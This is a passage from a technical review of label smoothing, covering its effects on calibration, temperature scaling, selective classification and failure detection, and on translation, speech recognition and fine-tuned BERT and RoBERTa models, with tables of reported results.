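A network with confidences of 0.95 and 0.65 also has an ECE of zero, but its NLL is 0.423, the average of 0.199 and 0.647. No temperature can turn the first network into the second, because every example in the first has the same logit gap, ln 4, and dividing by T leaves the gaps equal.

The table also includes a network that keeps part of the distinction, as real smoothed networks do, and an overconfident network whose logit gaps are all twice as large as they should be.

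| Network | T | Confidence, easy group | Confidence, hard group | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, as trained | 1 | 0.997 | 0.775 | 0.086 | 0.493 |
| Overconfident, scaled | 2 | 0.950 | 0.650 | 0 | 0.423 |
| Partly compressed, as trained | 1 | 0.850 | 0.750 | 0.100 | 0.461 |
| Partly compressed, scaled | 0.90 | 0.873 | 0.772 | 0.100 | 0.459 |
| Same confidence for all | 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0 | 0.500 |

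The overconfident network has the right ratio between its logit gaps on easy and hard examples, so a single temperature corrects both. The partly compressed network is underconfident on easy examples and overconfident on hard ones. Raising the temperature worsens the underconfidence and lowering it worsens the overconfidence, so the best T is close to 1 and barely improves calibration. This resembles Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, in which the smoothed networks had a T of 0.96 and stayed overconfident on their less confident predictions after scaling.

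The partly compressed network has a higher ECE than the one that has lost the distinction entirely. Yet histogram binning could completely repair the partly compressed network by replacing 0.85 with 0.95 and 0.75 with 0.65. Binning did nearly close the gap between smoothed and hard-target networks on three of the four data sets. Some of the deficit after temperature scaling may therefore be distortion that a more flexible correction can undo. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) proposes such a correction, in which the temperature varies with how far an example's top logit exceeds the others.

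### Tests of the proposed cause

Wang and colleagues looked for the loss of information in three ways. First, they searched for the best temperature on the test data itself after every epoch, which gives the lowest ECE any single temperature could achieve. With smoothing, this lowest ECE began to rise around epoch 10 on SVHN and CIFAR-10, and when the learning rate dropped on CIFAR-100 (epoch 100) and 20 Newsgroups (epoch 50). Stronger smoothing made the rise earlier and larger. Networks tend to learn easy examples first, so they suggest that the rise begins when the network starts fitting the hard examples while smoothing holds down its confidence in the easy ones.

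For the second test, they measured each training image's difficulty by when the network learned it, meaning the epoch after which the network always classified it correctly. With hard targets, the largest logits covered a wide range, and their distributions differed visibly between images learned at different times. With smoothing, the largest logits fell in a narrow range, and the distributions overlapped much more.

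This evidence is weaker than it looks. A narrow range is harmless by itself because a temperature below 1 can widen it, so only the overlap matters. Confidence also depends on the differences between logits, not just on the largest one. Finally, the evidence comes from training images, and smoothed networks show less variation on those than on new images.

In the third, they reversed the pressure on confidence. Negative smoothing strengths led to very low accuracy or failed training, so they used an "inverse focal loss" instead:

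loss = −(1 + p)^γ ln p

Here p is the probability of the labelled class and γ is a positive number. This loss gives extra weight to examples the network is already confident about, and it generally made the networks more overconfident. But after temperature scaling, it gave a lower ECE than ordinary hard-target training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. That supports the view that overconfidence does little harm if temperature scaling can remove it. On 20 Newsgroups, however, the ordinary focal loss did best, and with histogram binning there was no clear trend.

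NLL gives more direct evidence. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling cut the hard-target network's NLL from 0.468 to 0.294, while the smoothed network stayed at 0.366. After scaling, the Brier score, which averages the squared differences between predicted probabilities and labels, was also lower for hard targets (0.141) than for smoothing (0.153). Accuracy differed by only 0.4 points, too little to explain much of the gap in NLL. The smoothed network's probabilities were therefore less informative than they could have been, although part of the gap may again come from distortion that one temperature cannot fix. For the same reason, a temperature fitted to a smoothed network gives a less reliable estimate of refinement error.

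Guo, Ross and colleagues offer a related explanation based on how tightly the features cluster. In a CIFAR-10 run, misclassified test images moved closer to the average features of the wrong class as training went on. After epoch 350, the average loss on these images rose, and so did the network's ECE. They argue that because smoothing tightens clusters, it leaves the network too confident in its mistakes even after scaling. This fits Wang and colleagues' account, because a mistake near the centre of the wrong cluster looks like an easy example of that class. But the evidence comes from a single training run, during which many other things also changed.

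### Margin-based smoothing

If the trouble is that smoothing pulls every example towards the same logit gap, a penalty that ignores small gaps might avoid it. Liu and colleagues proposed one, called margin-based label smoothing. It trains on hard targets and adds

penalty = λ × sum over classes of max(0, largest logit − z_k − m)

A class adds to the penalty only when its logit is more than m below the largest. With ten classes, m = 6 and equal logits for the wrong classes, the penalty starts at a confidence of about 0.978. Below that, only the ordinary loss determines the confidence, so hard examples can keep smaller logit gaps than easy ones.

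Liu and colleagues show that ordinary smoothing is close to the case m = 0. The uniform part of the smoothed loss is the logarithm of the softmax denominator minus the average logit. That logarithm is at least the largest logit and exceeds it by at most ln K, so the uniform part is within ln K of the largest logit minus the average logit. Zhou and colleagues later used the m = 0 penalty, apart from a constant factor, in MaxSup. Smoothing and the m = 0 penalty behaved similarly on Tiny ImageNet. As their strength grew from 0.05 to 0.3, ECE rose from 3.2% to 18.0% with smoothing and from 2.5% to 21.9% with the penalty.

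They fixed λ at 0.1 and set m to 6 or 10, depending on the data set. The table compares the ECE (in per cent) of their networks without temperature scaling to that of hard-target networks with it.

| Data set | Network | Hard targets, scaled | Margin-based, as trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 1.86 | 1.64 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 2.01 | 1.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 2.34 | 1.16 |
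| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-101 | 2.51 | 1.38 |
| CUB-2011 | ResNet-101 | 2.00 | 2.78 |
| 20 Newsgroups | CNN | 3.01 | 5.40 |

Liu and colleagues state that their method wins this comparison in every case, but their figures contradict this on CUB-2011 and 20 Newsgroups. It wins on both when it is also temperature-scaled, with 1.72% and 2.09%.

The clearest wins are on CIFAR-10, against a weak baseline. After temperature scaling, Liu and colleagues' hard-target networks still had ECEs of 2.3% to 2.5%, with a fitted T of 3.9. Wang and colleagues' ResNets reached 0.7% to 1.0% on the same data set, with a T of 2.5 to 2.9 where the paper reports it. The networks differ, but a better choice of temperature might have removed much of the advantage. On CUB-2011, Liu and colleagues used no validation set and do not say which data they used to fit the temperature.

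*ACLS* (Park, Noh and colleagues, 2023) reports an even lower ECE of 1.05% for ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet, using a method that also adapts the amount of smoothing to each prediction. Its figures for ordinary smoothing (3.17%) and margin-based smoothing (1.64%) are identical to Liu and colleagues', so they are probably not an independent replication.

The most recent broad comparison is by Horowitz and Gal, who applied temperature scaling to hard targets, ordinary smoothing, margin-based smoothing and several other methods. Before scaling, their own method, which penalizes differences between the predictions for similar examples, was among the weaker ones by ECE. After scaling, it had the lowest NLL in seven of the eight image and tabular comparisons, so neither kind of smoothing can have been best in more than one. ECE before scaling therefore poorly predicted which method would do well afterwards.

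### Relying on held-out data

Park and colleagues object that corrections such as temperature scaling need held-out data and assume that this data comes from the same distribution as the data the model will receive in use. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *h-calibration*, favor correction after training because it works on a model that is already in use, needs no retraining, and can leave every predicted class unchanged. They also cite a dozen papers with negative reports on methods that act during training, a group that includes label smoothing, other regularizers and ensembles.

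Temperature scaling needs little validation data because it fits only one number. When Wang and colleagues varied the validation set from 1,000 to 5,000 images (200 to 1,000 documents for 20 Newsgroups), a small set was enough for a low ECE, while histogram binning needed more data. Hard targets kept their overall advantage across these sizes.

Choosing α well for label smoothing also takes held-out data, plus a new training run for every value tried. Smoothing has a real advantage over temperature scaling only if no labelled data can be held out. In that case, a conventional α of 0.05 or 0.1 is a reasonable guess for a network that is likely to be overconfident, but nobody can check whether it worked without held-out labels.

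A more serious problem is that temperature scaling works poorly when the test data differ from the data used to fit T, according to earlier findings cited by Liu and colleagues. They add that nobody had properly investigated label smoothing or their own method under the same conditions. To stay calibrated, a smoothed network's confidence would have to fall by as much as its accuracy, and there is no obvious reason why it would.

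Temperature scaling can also worsen calibration when the labels used to fit T hide disagreement among annotators. Most data sets record only the majority vote when people disagree about an example. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* with a small artificial three-class task. In one cluster of points, 70% of annotators would choose one class and 30% another, so the majority label is always the first. Fitting T to the majority labels gave T = 0.62, which raised confidence. ECE fell from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against majority labels, but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against labels drawn from the annotators' actual distribution.

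The same bias appears with real annotators. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 images that many people had labelled, Tao and colleagues found a T of 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with the full distribution of answers. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) compared the two ways of fitting T in nine configurations covering images and language. Fitting on single labels gave a worse Brier score every time, by 0.002 to 0.134, with larger gaps for language. The smallest gap would hardly matter in practice. Isotonic regression, a more flexible correction, had the same problem, so the labels are the main cause.

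These results don't show that label smoothing would do better, since it spreads the same α over every example whether or not people disagree about it. Tao and colleagues instead soften the labels when fitting the temperature. One version needs only majority labels and softens them based on the model's confidence. It cut the ECE against annotators' answers by 9% to 77% relative to ordinary temperature scaling. Another version fits T on one randomly chosen annotator's answer per example and worked as well as fitting it on the full distribution of answers.

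## Telling right answers from wrong ones by confidence

Calibration compares confidence with accuracy over groups of predictions. Someone deciding which individual answers to trust also needs the wrong answers to have lower confidence than the right ones. The network in the earlier example, which has a confidence of 0.8 on every input, can be accurate and well calibrated, but its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Conversely, raising every confidence to the tenth power would ruin calibration but leave the order of the predictions unchanged.

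### Selective classification

In selective classification, a model may decline to answer. A diagnostic system, for instance, could refer uncertain cases to a doctor. The user sets a threshold, and the model answers only when its confidence reaches it. Two numbers describe the result:

coverage = answers given / all cases

risk = wrong answers given / answers given

Lowering the threshold increases coverage. The risk-coverage curve plots the risk at every level of coverage. At 100% coverage, the risk is the ordinary error rate.

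Suppose two networks each classify ten images and get eight right. Both have the same ten confidence values, which average 0.8, so each network's average confidence equals its accuracy. Network A makes its mistakes on its two least confident predictions, and network B makes them on its second and seventh most confident.

| Coverage | Risk, network A | Risk, network B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 50% |
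| 50% | 0% | 20% |
| 80% | 0% | 25% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage. It is 3% for network A and 24% for network B.

AURC depends on accuracy as well as ranking, because even a perfect ranking has to include the mistakes eventually. If the error rate is r, a perfect ranking has zero risk up to a coverage of 1 − r. Beyond that, every further answer is wrong. Averaged over a large test set, this gives

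AURC of a perfect ranking = r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)

Subtracting this from the measured AURC leaves the part due to imperfect ranking.

### Lower error overall, higher error among confident answers

The most controlled tests come from Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*. They trained ResNet-50 and ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer, from scratch on ImageNet, changing only α between runs. They left out mixup and similar methods because these also alter the labels. They tested on 40,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and set aside the other 10,000.

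The table gives their results in per cent. The last column subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking, calculated from each network's error rate.

| Network | α | Error at full coverage | AURC | AURC due to imperfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0 (hard targets) | 23.0 | 6.55 | 3.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 22.6 | 7.25 | 4.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.2 | 22.6 | 7.62 | 4.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.3 | 22.7 | 7.89 | 5.1 |
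| ViT-S/16 | 0 (hard targets) | 25.9 | 7.51 | 3.8 |
| ViT-S/16 | 0.1 | 25.3 | 7.68 | 4.2 |
| ViT-S/16 | 0.2 | 25.0 | 7.93 | 4.5 |
| ViT-S/16 | 0.3 | 25.1 | 8.26 | 4.8 |

Every smoothed network makes slightly fewer errors than its hard-target counterpart when it answers every case, but has a higher AURC. The risk-coverage curves cross at high coverage, so the smoothed networks soon have the higher risk as the threshold rises and coverage falls. The ranking by confidence also gets steadily worse as α increases, while the error rate barely changes between α = 0.1 and α = 0.3.

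Xia and colleagues also trained DeepLabV3+, a semantic segmentation network, which classifies every pixel of an image, on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. AURC rose from 0.49% with hard targets to 0.75% at α = 0.1, 0.93% at 0.2 and 0.90% at 0.3, so here the harm levelled off. Segmentation quality, measured by the average overlap between predicted and true regions, was 71.8% with hard targets and between 71.7% and 72.3% with smoothing. In one scene, both the hard-target network and the one with α = 0.2 mistook part of a sidewalk for road. The hard-target network was much less certain about those pixels, so rejecting low-confidence predictions could have caught the mistake.

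The effect looks largest when the user tolerates very little error. These were the coverages for ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a risk limit of 1%.

| Training | Coverage at 1% risk | Images answered, out of 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard targets | 15.66% | about 6,260 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.1 | 0.05% | about 20 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.2 | 0.06% | about 24 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.3 | 0.02% | about 8 |

Xia and colleagues point out that the smoothed networks are useless for such an application. But the near-zero coverage figures exaggerate the difference between the networks. A single mistake among the 99 most confident answers puts the risk above 1%. Each smoothed network made a mistake within roughly its 25 most confident answers, and its risk never fell back to 1%. A network whose risk later settled at 1.1% would have the same near-zero coverage as one whose risk settled at 5%. AURC is a steadier measure,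 and at α = 0.1 it rises by about 10% for ResNet-50 and by only 2% for the transformer.

### Repeated runs on smaller images

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, had already found the problem in convolutional networks. They trained several kinds of network three times each and tested whether methods known for improving calibration also help detect mistakes. Most, including mixup and focal loss, generally made detection worse, and label smoothing worsened it the most on CIFAR-10.

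The table shows AURC in per cent. The last two columns show the percentage of a network's wrong answers that pass the threshold when 95% of its right answers do.

| Data set | Network | AURC, hard targets | AURC, smoothed | Errors let through, hard targets | Errors let through, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 0.99 ± 0.13 | 2.45 ± 0.27 | 45.0 | 44.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet | 0.49 ± 0.03 | 1.67 ± 0.29 | 32.9 | 34.2 |
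| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 0.62 ± 0.03 | 1.94 ± 0.23 | 38.2 | 40.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvMixer | 0.83 ± 0.14 | 1.85 ± 0.11 | 42.3 | 41.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 9.39 ± 0.24 | 11.12 ± 0.04 | 66.0 | 63.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide-ResNet | 5.20 ± 0.17 | 5.83 ± 0.35 | 59.2 | 58.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | 6.74 ± 0.07 | 7.62 ± 0.23 | 61.6 | 62.4 |

On CIFAR-10, smoothing more than doubled AURC for all four networks, and the increases were far larger than the spread between runs. Almost all of the rise comes from worse ranking rather than a change in accuracy. For ResNet-110, a perfect ranking would have had an AURC of 0.20% with hard targets and 0.19% with smoothing. The proportional increases on CIFAR-100 were smaller, between 12% and 18%.

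The last two columns are an exception to the general pattern. At that threshold, smoothing changes the share of errors that get through by about two points at most, and lowers it as often as it raises it. The threshold is lenient, letting through about 92% of all answers for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. Smoothing therefore does little harm when a user wants to reject only the most doubtful few per cent of answers. Most of the harm is among the confident predictions, which fits the crossing curves that Xia and colleagues found.

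The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Replacing hard targets with smoothed ones lowered ResNet-110's AUROC from 90.8% to 81.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.0% to 82.9% on CIFAR-100.

Zhu and colleagues saw similar harm on ImageNet with ResNet-18. In their CIFAR-10 plots, the confidences of right and wrong answers overlapped more with smoothing. They also report that smoothing lowered overall ECE but raised the ECE of correctly classified examples. This last result adds little, because accuracy among correct predictions is 100% in every bin. ECE on those examples is therefore one minus their average confidence, so anything that lowers their confidence raises it, even if every right answer still has higher confidence than every wrong one.

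Temperature scaling does not fix this. With two classes, dividing the logits by T never changes how predictions rank by confidence. With more classes, it can change the ranking slightly, because the effect on the top probability depends on how the other logits are spread. When Zhu and colleagues fitted T on validation data, failure detection became slightly worse than for their baseline. Even the best T for the test set barely improved it.

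### Accurate public models that rank badly

Galil and colleagues (2023) and Cattelan and Silva (2024) tested large collections of pre-trained ImageNet classifiers and found that many accurate ones were surprisingly poor at selective classification. Label smoothing may help explain this. Xia and colleagues looked up the training recipes of the underperforming models and found that many included it. Recipes in popular model libraries are designed to maximize top-1 accuracy, and smoothing is so common in them that some papers do not mention it.

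These models also differ in data augmentation, architecture and training length, so the survey alone can't show that smoothing causes the weakness. The runs in which only α changed are better evidence. For users, the survey mainly means that a downloaded model may have this weakness even if its documentation doesn't mention smoothing.

### How smoothing acts on the top logit

Xia and colleagues trace the worse ranking to the gradient. With a hard target q, the gradient of the loss on logit k is p_k − q_k. With smoothing, it is p_k − (1 − α)q_k − α/K. The difference between the two is

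extra gradient = α(q_k − 1/K)

Training moves each logit against its gradient, so a positive value is an extra downward push. Consider the network's largest logit. If the prediction is right, q_k is 1 and smoothing pushes the logit down by an extra α(1 − 1/K). If it is wrong, q_k is 0 and smoothing pushes the logit up by α/K. Let P_error be the chance that the prediction is wrong, given the input. The average extra push is then

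average extra downward push = α(1 − P_error − 1/K)

With α = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the downward push on the top logit is 0.095 when P_error is 0.05 but only 0.040 when P_error is 0.6. Smoothing therefore suppresses the top logit more when the answer is likely to be right.

The upward push on wrong answers, which Zhou and colleagues call error amplification, is only 0.0001 here. Almost all of the imbalance comes from lowering the logits of right answers.

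An uneven push does not necessarily change the ranking. A network that fitted the smoothed targets perfectly would turn a true probability P for its chosen class into (1 − α)P + α/K. In the example, 0.95 becomes 0.855 and 0.40 becomes 0.360. These drops of 0.095 and 0.040 match the two pushes, and the more reliable answer still has the higher confidence. Smoothing would then change every confidence but keep their order, so the risk-coverage curve would stay the same.

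Real networks fit some inputs much better than others. Suppose a partly trained network has a confidence of 0.95 on two inputs, but its answer has a 95% chance of being right on the first and a 40% chance on the second. These are the average gradients on the top logit.

| Chance the answer is right | Downward push, hard targets | Downward push, smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 | 0.095 |
| 40% | 0.550 | 0.590 |
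| Difference | 0.550 | 0.495 |

With or without smoothing, training lowers the unreliable answer's logit more than the reliable one's. This difference separates the two answers, and smoothing shrinks it by the fraction α, here 10%. The same reduction applies to any two equally confident predictions. If training stops before the network has fully separated the two answers, or if the separation carries over poorly to new images, smoothing leaves them closer together.

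The argument correctly predicts the direction of the effect and that larger α does more harm, as happened on ImageNet. It is less clear whether the argument explains the size of the effect. A 10% weaker separating push seems a small cause for AURC more than doubling on CIFAR-10. The calculation also covers only the first step of backpropagation, while each weight update affects many examples at once.

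The finite best logit gap probably contributes too. With hard targets, training can keep raising confidence on the clearest examples above confidence on the moderately clear ones. Smoothing gives both the same best gap, so their confidences end up close together, and small errors in the fit can determine their ranking. This would explain why the damage is greatest among the most confident answers. It also resembles Wang and colleagues' account of calibration, in which smoothing removes information about which examples are hard.

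### Logit normalisation

The information is not entirely gone, because a different way of scoring the same outputs recovers much of the ranking. Cattelan and Silva had proposed logit normalisation, which replaces the top softmax probability with the top logit divided by the overall size of the logits. One form first subtracts the average logit from each, so that the logits sum to zero, and then computes

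score = largest logit / (|z_1|^p + … + |z_K|^p)^(1/p)

When p = 2, the denominator is the ordinary length of the logit vector. Users can choose p using held-out data. The method needs no retraining and leaves the predicted class unchanged.

Two ten-class predictions with the same softmax confidence can have very different scores. For example, the other nine classes may share the remaining probability equally in one prediction, while a single class has nearly all of it in the other.

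| | Prediction A | Prediction B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top class | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Probability of the strongest rival | 0.022 | 0.19 |
| Largest logit, average subtracted | 3.23 | 5.31 |
| Length of the logit vector (p = 2) | 3.40 | 7.33 |
| Normalised score | 0.95 | 0.72 |

A and B have the same softmax confidence, but the normalised score ranks B below A. B has the larger top logit, but its other logits are large as well. Xia and colleagues show that, at a given softmax confidence, normalisation generally gives a lower score to a prediction with a larger top logit. This helps because smoothing holds down the top logit more on likely right answers, so an unusually large top logit at a given confidence is a sign that the answer may be wrong.

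On ImageNet, normalisation raised the coverage of the ResNet-50 with α = 0.2 from 0.06% to 22.31% at the 1% risk limit, so the smoothed network's logits still contained enough information to identify thousands of reliable answers. Wang and colleagues' idea of lost information therefore needs some qualification, since part of what looks lost in the softmax confidence is still present in the full set of logits. The hard-target network's coverage was lower, at 15.66%, but that figure uses plain softmax confidence, so the comparison does not show that smoothing itself improves ranking.

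Normalisation discards whatever the overall size of the logits reveals about how clear an example is, because doubling all the logits leaves the score unchanged. That may be why it helps some models and not others, as Xia and colleagues note of Cattelan and Silva's results. With two classes, the centred logits are equal and opposite, so every prediction gets the same score and the method cannot rank them. The score is also not a probability, so a user who needs calibrated confidence as well as good ranking has to fit a second correction that converts scores into probabilities.

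Zhu and colleagues suggest changing the training instead, by combining two methods of finding flat minima, which are solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. This lowered confidence on wrong answers while keeping it high on right ones, and improved both failure detection and calibration. Xia and colleagues used one such method to train their transformer to a decent accuracy, and smoothing at α = 0.1 did less harm to it than to their ResNet-50. The networks differ in too many other ways to credit the flat minima, but training each network with and without the method would be an easy test.

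## Language and speech models

A language model is also a classifier. Its classes are tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters), and it makes one prediction for every position in a text. It can have a very large number of classes, such as the roughly 256,000 in Google's Gemma 2 models. With that many classes and α = 0.1, the wrong tokens together still get a tenth of the probability, but the target for each is only 0.0000004. The best logit gap is 14.65, compared with 9.11 for a thousand classes.

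A sentence usually has several valid continuations, but the training text contains only one. A good model should divide its probability among the sensible continuations, but label smoothing adds the same target probability to a synonym as to an absurd token. The output is also a sequence, whose probability is the product of its token probabilities. Translation and speech systems commonly look for a probable sequence with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial sequences and extends them one token at a time. Smoothing can therefore affect the search as well as the individual predictions.

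### Translation

The best-known result comes from the paper that introduced the Transformer. As Müller and colleagues report, smoothing with α = 0.1 raised the BLEU score for English-to-German translation from 25.3 to 25.8 but worsened perplexity from 4.67 to 4.92. Perplexity is the exponential of the NLL per token, so lower is better. Some rise in perplexity is unsurprising because smoothing lowers the target probability of the reference token. BLEU depends only on the words in the finished translation.

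Müller and colleagues used their replication to test whether better calibration explains the BLEU gain. Temperature scaling of the hard-target model (T = 1.13) cut ECE from 0.056 to 0.018, about as much as smoothing did (to 0.019). Raising the temperature also improved the hard-target model's BLEU slightly, but not enough to match the smoothed model, so calibration explains only part of the gain. The hard-target model had better NLL than the smoothed model at every temperature they tried.

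The gain also depends on the model's other regularization. Pereyra and colleagues tested smoothing with and without dropout on English-to-German translation, and *On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) did the same. The table gives BLEU scores.

| Source | Dropout | Hard targets | Smoothed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereyra and colleagues | No | 21.24 | 22.42 | 1.18 |
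| Pereyra and colleagues | Yes | 23.41 | 23.52 | 0.11 |
| Wang, Tu and colleagues | No | 23.03 | 24.51 | 1.48 |
| Wang, Tu and colleagues | Yes | 27.52 | 27.65 | 0.13 |

Dropout removes about 90% of the benefit in both studies. The gain of 0.11, averaged over five runs, is very small but probably real, since it is about 2.2 standard errors from zero.

Smoothing helps more when the search is wider. Wang, Tu and colleagues used a beam of 10 for the scores above. When they widened it to 100, the score of the hard-target model with dropout fell to 26.93 while that of the smoothed model stayed at 27.68, so the gain from smoothing grew from 0.13 to 0.75.

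### Speech recognition

Chorowski and Jaitly (2016), in *Towards better decoding and language model integration in sequence to sequence models*, trained a network to transcribe speech one character at a time, using recordings of people reading newspaper text. They tried two kinds of non-uniform smoothing. Unigram smoothing gives more of the spare probability to common characters, and neighbourhood smoothing gives it to characters that are nearby in the transcript. Pereyra and colleagues later compared uniform smoothing with the same baseline figures. The table gives word error rates in per cent, averaged over two runs.

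| Training targets | Without a separate language model | With a trigram language model |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 14.2 | 8.9 |
| Unigram smoothing | 10.6 | 7.0 |
| Neighbourhood smoothing | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| Uniform smoothing | 11.3 | – |

Müller and colleagues list a fall in error rate from 8.9% to 7.0% or 6.7% as a success of label smoothing, but that result came from the two non-uniform kinds. Uniform smoothing cut the error rate from 14.2% to 11.3%. This removed a fifth of the errors, far more than any gain on images with clean labels. On TIMIT, a smaller set of recordings, Pereyra and colleagues found that uniform smoothing cut the phoneme error rate from 23.2% to 21.6% in a network that already had dropout, a difference of about 3.6 standard errors.

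Chorowski and Jaitly also separated the effect on search from the effect on prediction. Raising the temperature of the hard-target network doesn't change its most probable character at each step, but it helped beam search find better transcripts. An overconfident network gives plausible alternatives so little probability that the search drops them too early. Neighbourhood smoothing removed the need to tune the temperature. It also lowered the error rate by nearly 3 points when the network took only the most probable character at each step, so it had improved the predictions as well as the search.

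A later paper, *An analysis of incorporating an external language model into a sequence-to-sequence model* (2017), used neighbourhood smoothing with 72 characters as classes but dropped it for a version with 1,024 word pieces, because smoothing gave a weaker model. The paper gives no figures for this. The larger number of classes may not be the cause, since neighbouring word pieces are also less likely than neighbouring characters to be plausible mistakes.

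### Calibration during generation

Müller and colleagues measured their translation model's calibration by giving it the reference translation up to each token it had to predict. In use, a model works from its own earlier output, including any mistakes.

Wang, Tu and colleagues measured calibration during generation. They worked out which edits would turn each generated translation into the reference, and counted a token as correct if it needed no edit. For an English-to-German model trained with label smoothing, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 1.39 points when the model was given a correct prefix and 15.83 points during generation. Good calibration with a correct prefix is therefore a poor guide to calibration during generation.

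Smoothing still reduced ECE during generation, from 20.75% to 14.26% with dropout in both models and a beam size of 10. The share of overconfident tokens fell from 52.3% to 39.7%, while the share of underconfident ones rose from 10.1% to 14.1%. The remaining overconfidence may be overstated, since a valid synonym counts as a mistake if the reference uses a different word.

Varying α by token also worked better than fixing it. Wang, Tu and colleagues set α to 0.3 for tokens that an earlier model gave a confidence above 0.7, to zero for those below 0.3, and to 0.1 for the rest. ECE fell to 5.07%, and BLEU rose slightly, from 27.65 to 27.76.

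### Sampling from a smoothed model

Smoothing can seriously harm systems that draw tokens at random according to the model's probabilities instead of searching for the most probable sequence. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied minimum-Bayes-risk decoding in *DC-MBR*. This method samples many translations and picks the one most similar, on average, to the others. The table gives their English-to-German results with 50 samples per sentence, scored by BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality. The last column shows the effect of sampling at a lower temperature.

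| Smoothing strength α | Beam search | Minimum Bayes risk | Minimum Bayes risk, lower temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (hard targets) | 65.0 | 68.7 | 70.1 |
| 0.1 | 64.2 | 52.1 | 69.4 |
| 0.2 | 64.9 | 31.3 | 69.8 |
| 0.3 | 64.6 | 21.0 | 69.8 |

This happens because small changes to each token's probability compound over a sentence. If a model matches its smoothed targets exactly, with α = 0.1, each step has about a 10% chance of producing a token drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. The chance that a 30-token sample contains no such token is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so almost every sample contains nonsense. Beam search mostly ignores those improbable tokens, so its scores hardly change.

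Lowering the temperature works well because label smoothing spreads the unwanted probability over so many tokens. With 32,000 tokens and α = 0.1, the logit gap that minimizes the smoothed loss is 12.57. Dividing it by T = 0.8 gives 15.71, which reduces the total probability of the wrong tokens from 10% to about 0.5%. Yan and colleagues recovered nearly all of the lost quality this way, without retraining, but no smoothed model in the table beats the hard-target model with the same decoding method.

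### Pretraining

Evidence on smoothing for language models trained from scratch is scarce and old. Pereyra and colleagues trained a recurrent network to predict the next word on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text. Smoothing lowered test perplexity from 78.4 to 76.6, and using the confidence penalty instead lowered it to 74.7.

Smoothing improved perplexity on the Penn Treebank but worsened it for the Transformer. One likely reason is overfitting, since the Penn Treebank network made 55 passes over a small data set. Large language models are usually trained on most of their text only once or a few times, so there is less overfitting to correct. The Penn Treebank result is therefore weak evidence that smoothing would help in modern pretraining.

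### Fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, fine-tuned two pre-trained text models, BERT and RoBERTa, on three tasks. For each task they tested the models on familiar data, from the same source as the training set, and on shifted data from elsewhere:

- deciding whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI, then the more varied MNLI)
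- recognising paraphrases (questions from Quora, then posts from Twitter)
- choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage (SWAG, then the deliberately harder HellaSWAG)

Their smoothed targets assign a probability of 0.9 to the labelled class, which corresponds to an α of 0.15, 0.2 and 0.13 for the three tasks. The table gives ECE in per cent, averaged over five runs. They fitted the temperatures on familiar data only.

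| Test data | BERT, hard | BERT, smoothed | BERT, hard and scaled | RoBERTa, hard | RoBERTa, smoothed | RoBERTa, hard and scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (familiar) | 2.54 | 7.12 | 1.14 | 1.93 | 6.38 | 0.84 |
| Quora (familiar) | 2.71 | 6.33 | 0.97 | 2.33 | 6.11 | 0.88 |
| SWAG (familiar) | 2.49 | 10.01 | 0.85 | 1.76 | 8.81 | 0.76 |
| MNLI (shifted) | 7.03 | 3.74 | 3.61 | 3.62 | 4.50 | 1.46 |
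| Twitter (shifted) | 8.51 | 6.30 | 7.15 | 9.55 | 8.91 | 7.86 |
| HellaSWAG (shifted) | 12.62 | 5.73 | 12.83 | 11.93 | 2.14 | 11.22 |

On familiar data, smoothing made calibration worse in all six cases, by 3.6 to 7.5 points. The hard-target models were already well calibrated there, so smoothing had little overconfidence to remove. On shifted data, smoothing improved calibration in five of six cases, all except RoBERTa on MNLI.

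The HellaSWAG results also show that a fitted temperature can fail when the data change. The best temperature for BERT was 0.99 on SWAG but 3.61 on HellaSWAG, so scaling with the SWAG value barely improved calibration there.

The smoothed models may have had an advantage on HellaSWAG mainly because they were less confident to begin with, rather than because they recognised the harder questions better. RoBERTa's accuracy with hard targets fell from 82% on SWAG to 42% on HellaSWAG, and its ECE implies that its average confidence fell from roughly 82% to 54%. If smoothing left accuracy about the same, the smoothed model's average confidence fell from roughly 74% to 42%, a similar drop of about 30 points. Its lower confidence was closer to its accuracy on HellaSWAG but made its calibration worse on SWAG.

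*On the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models using Mixup* (2022) reports the same pattern for both models, including the exception for RoBERTa on MNLI. The two sets of results agree so closely that they may not be independent.

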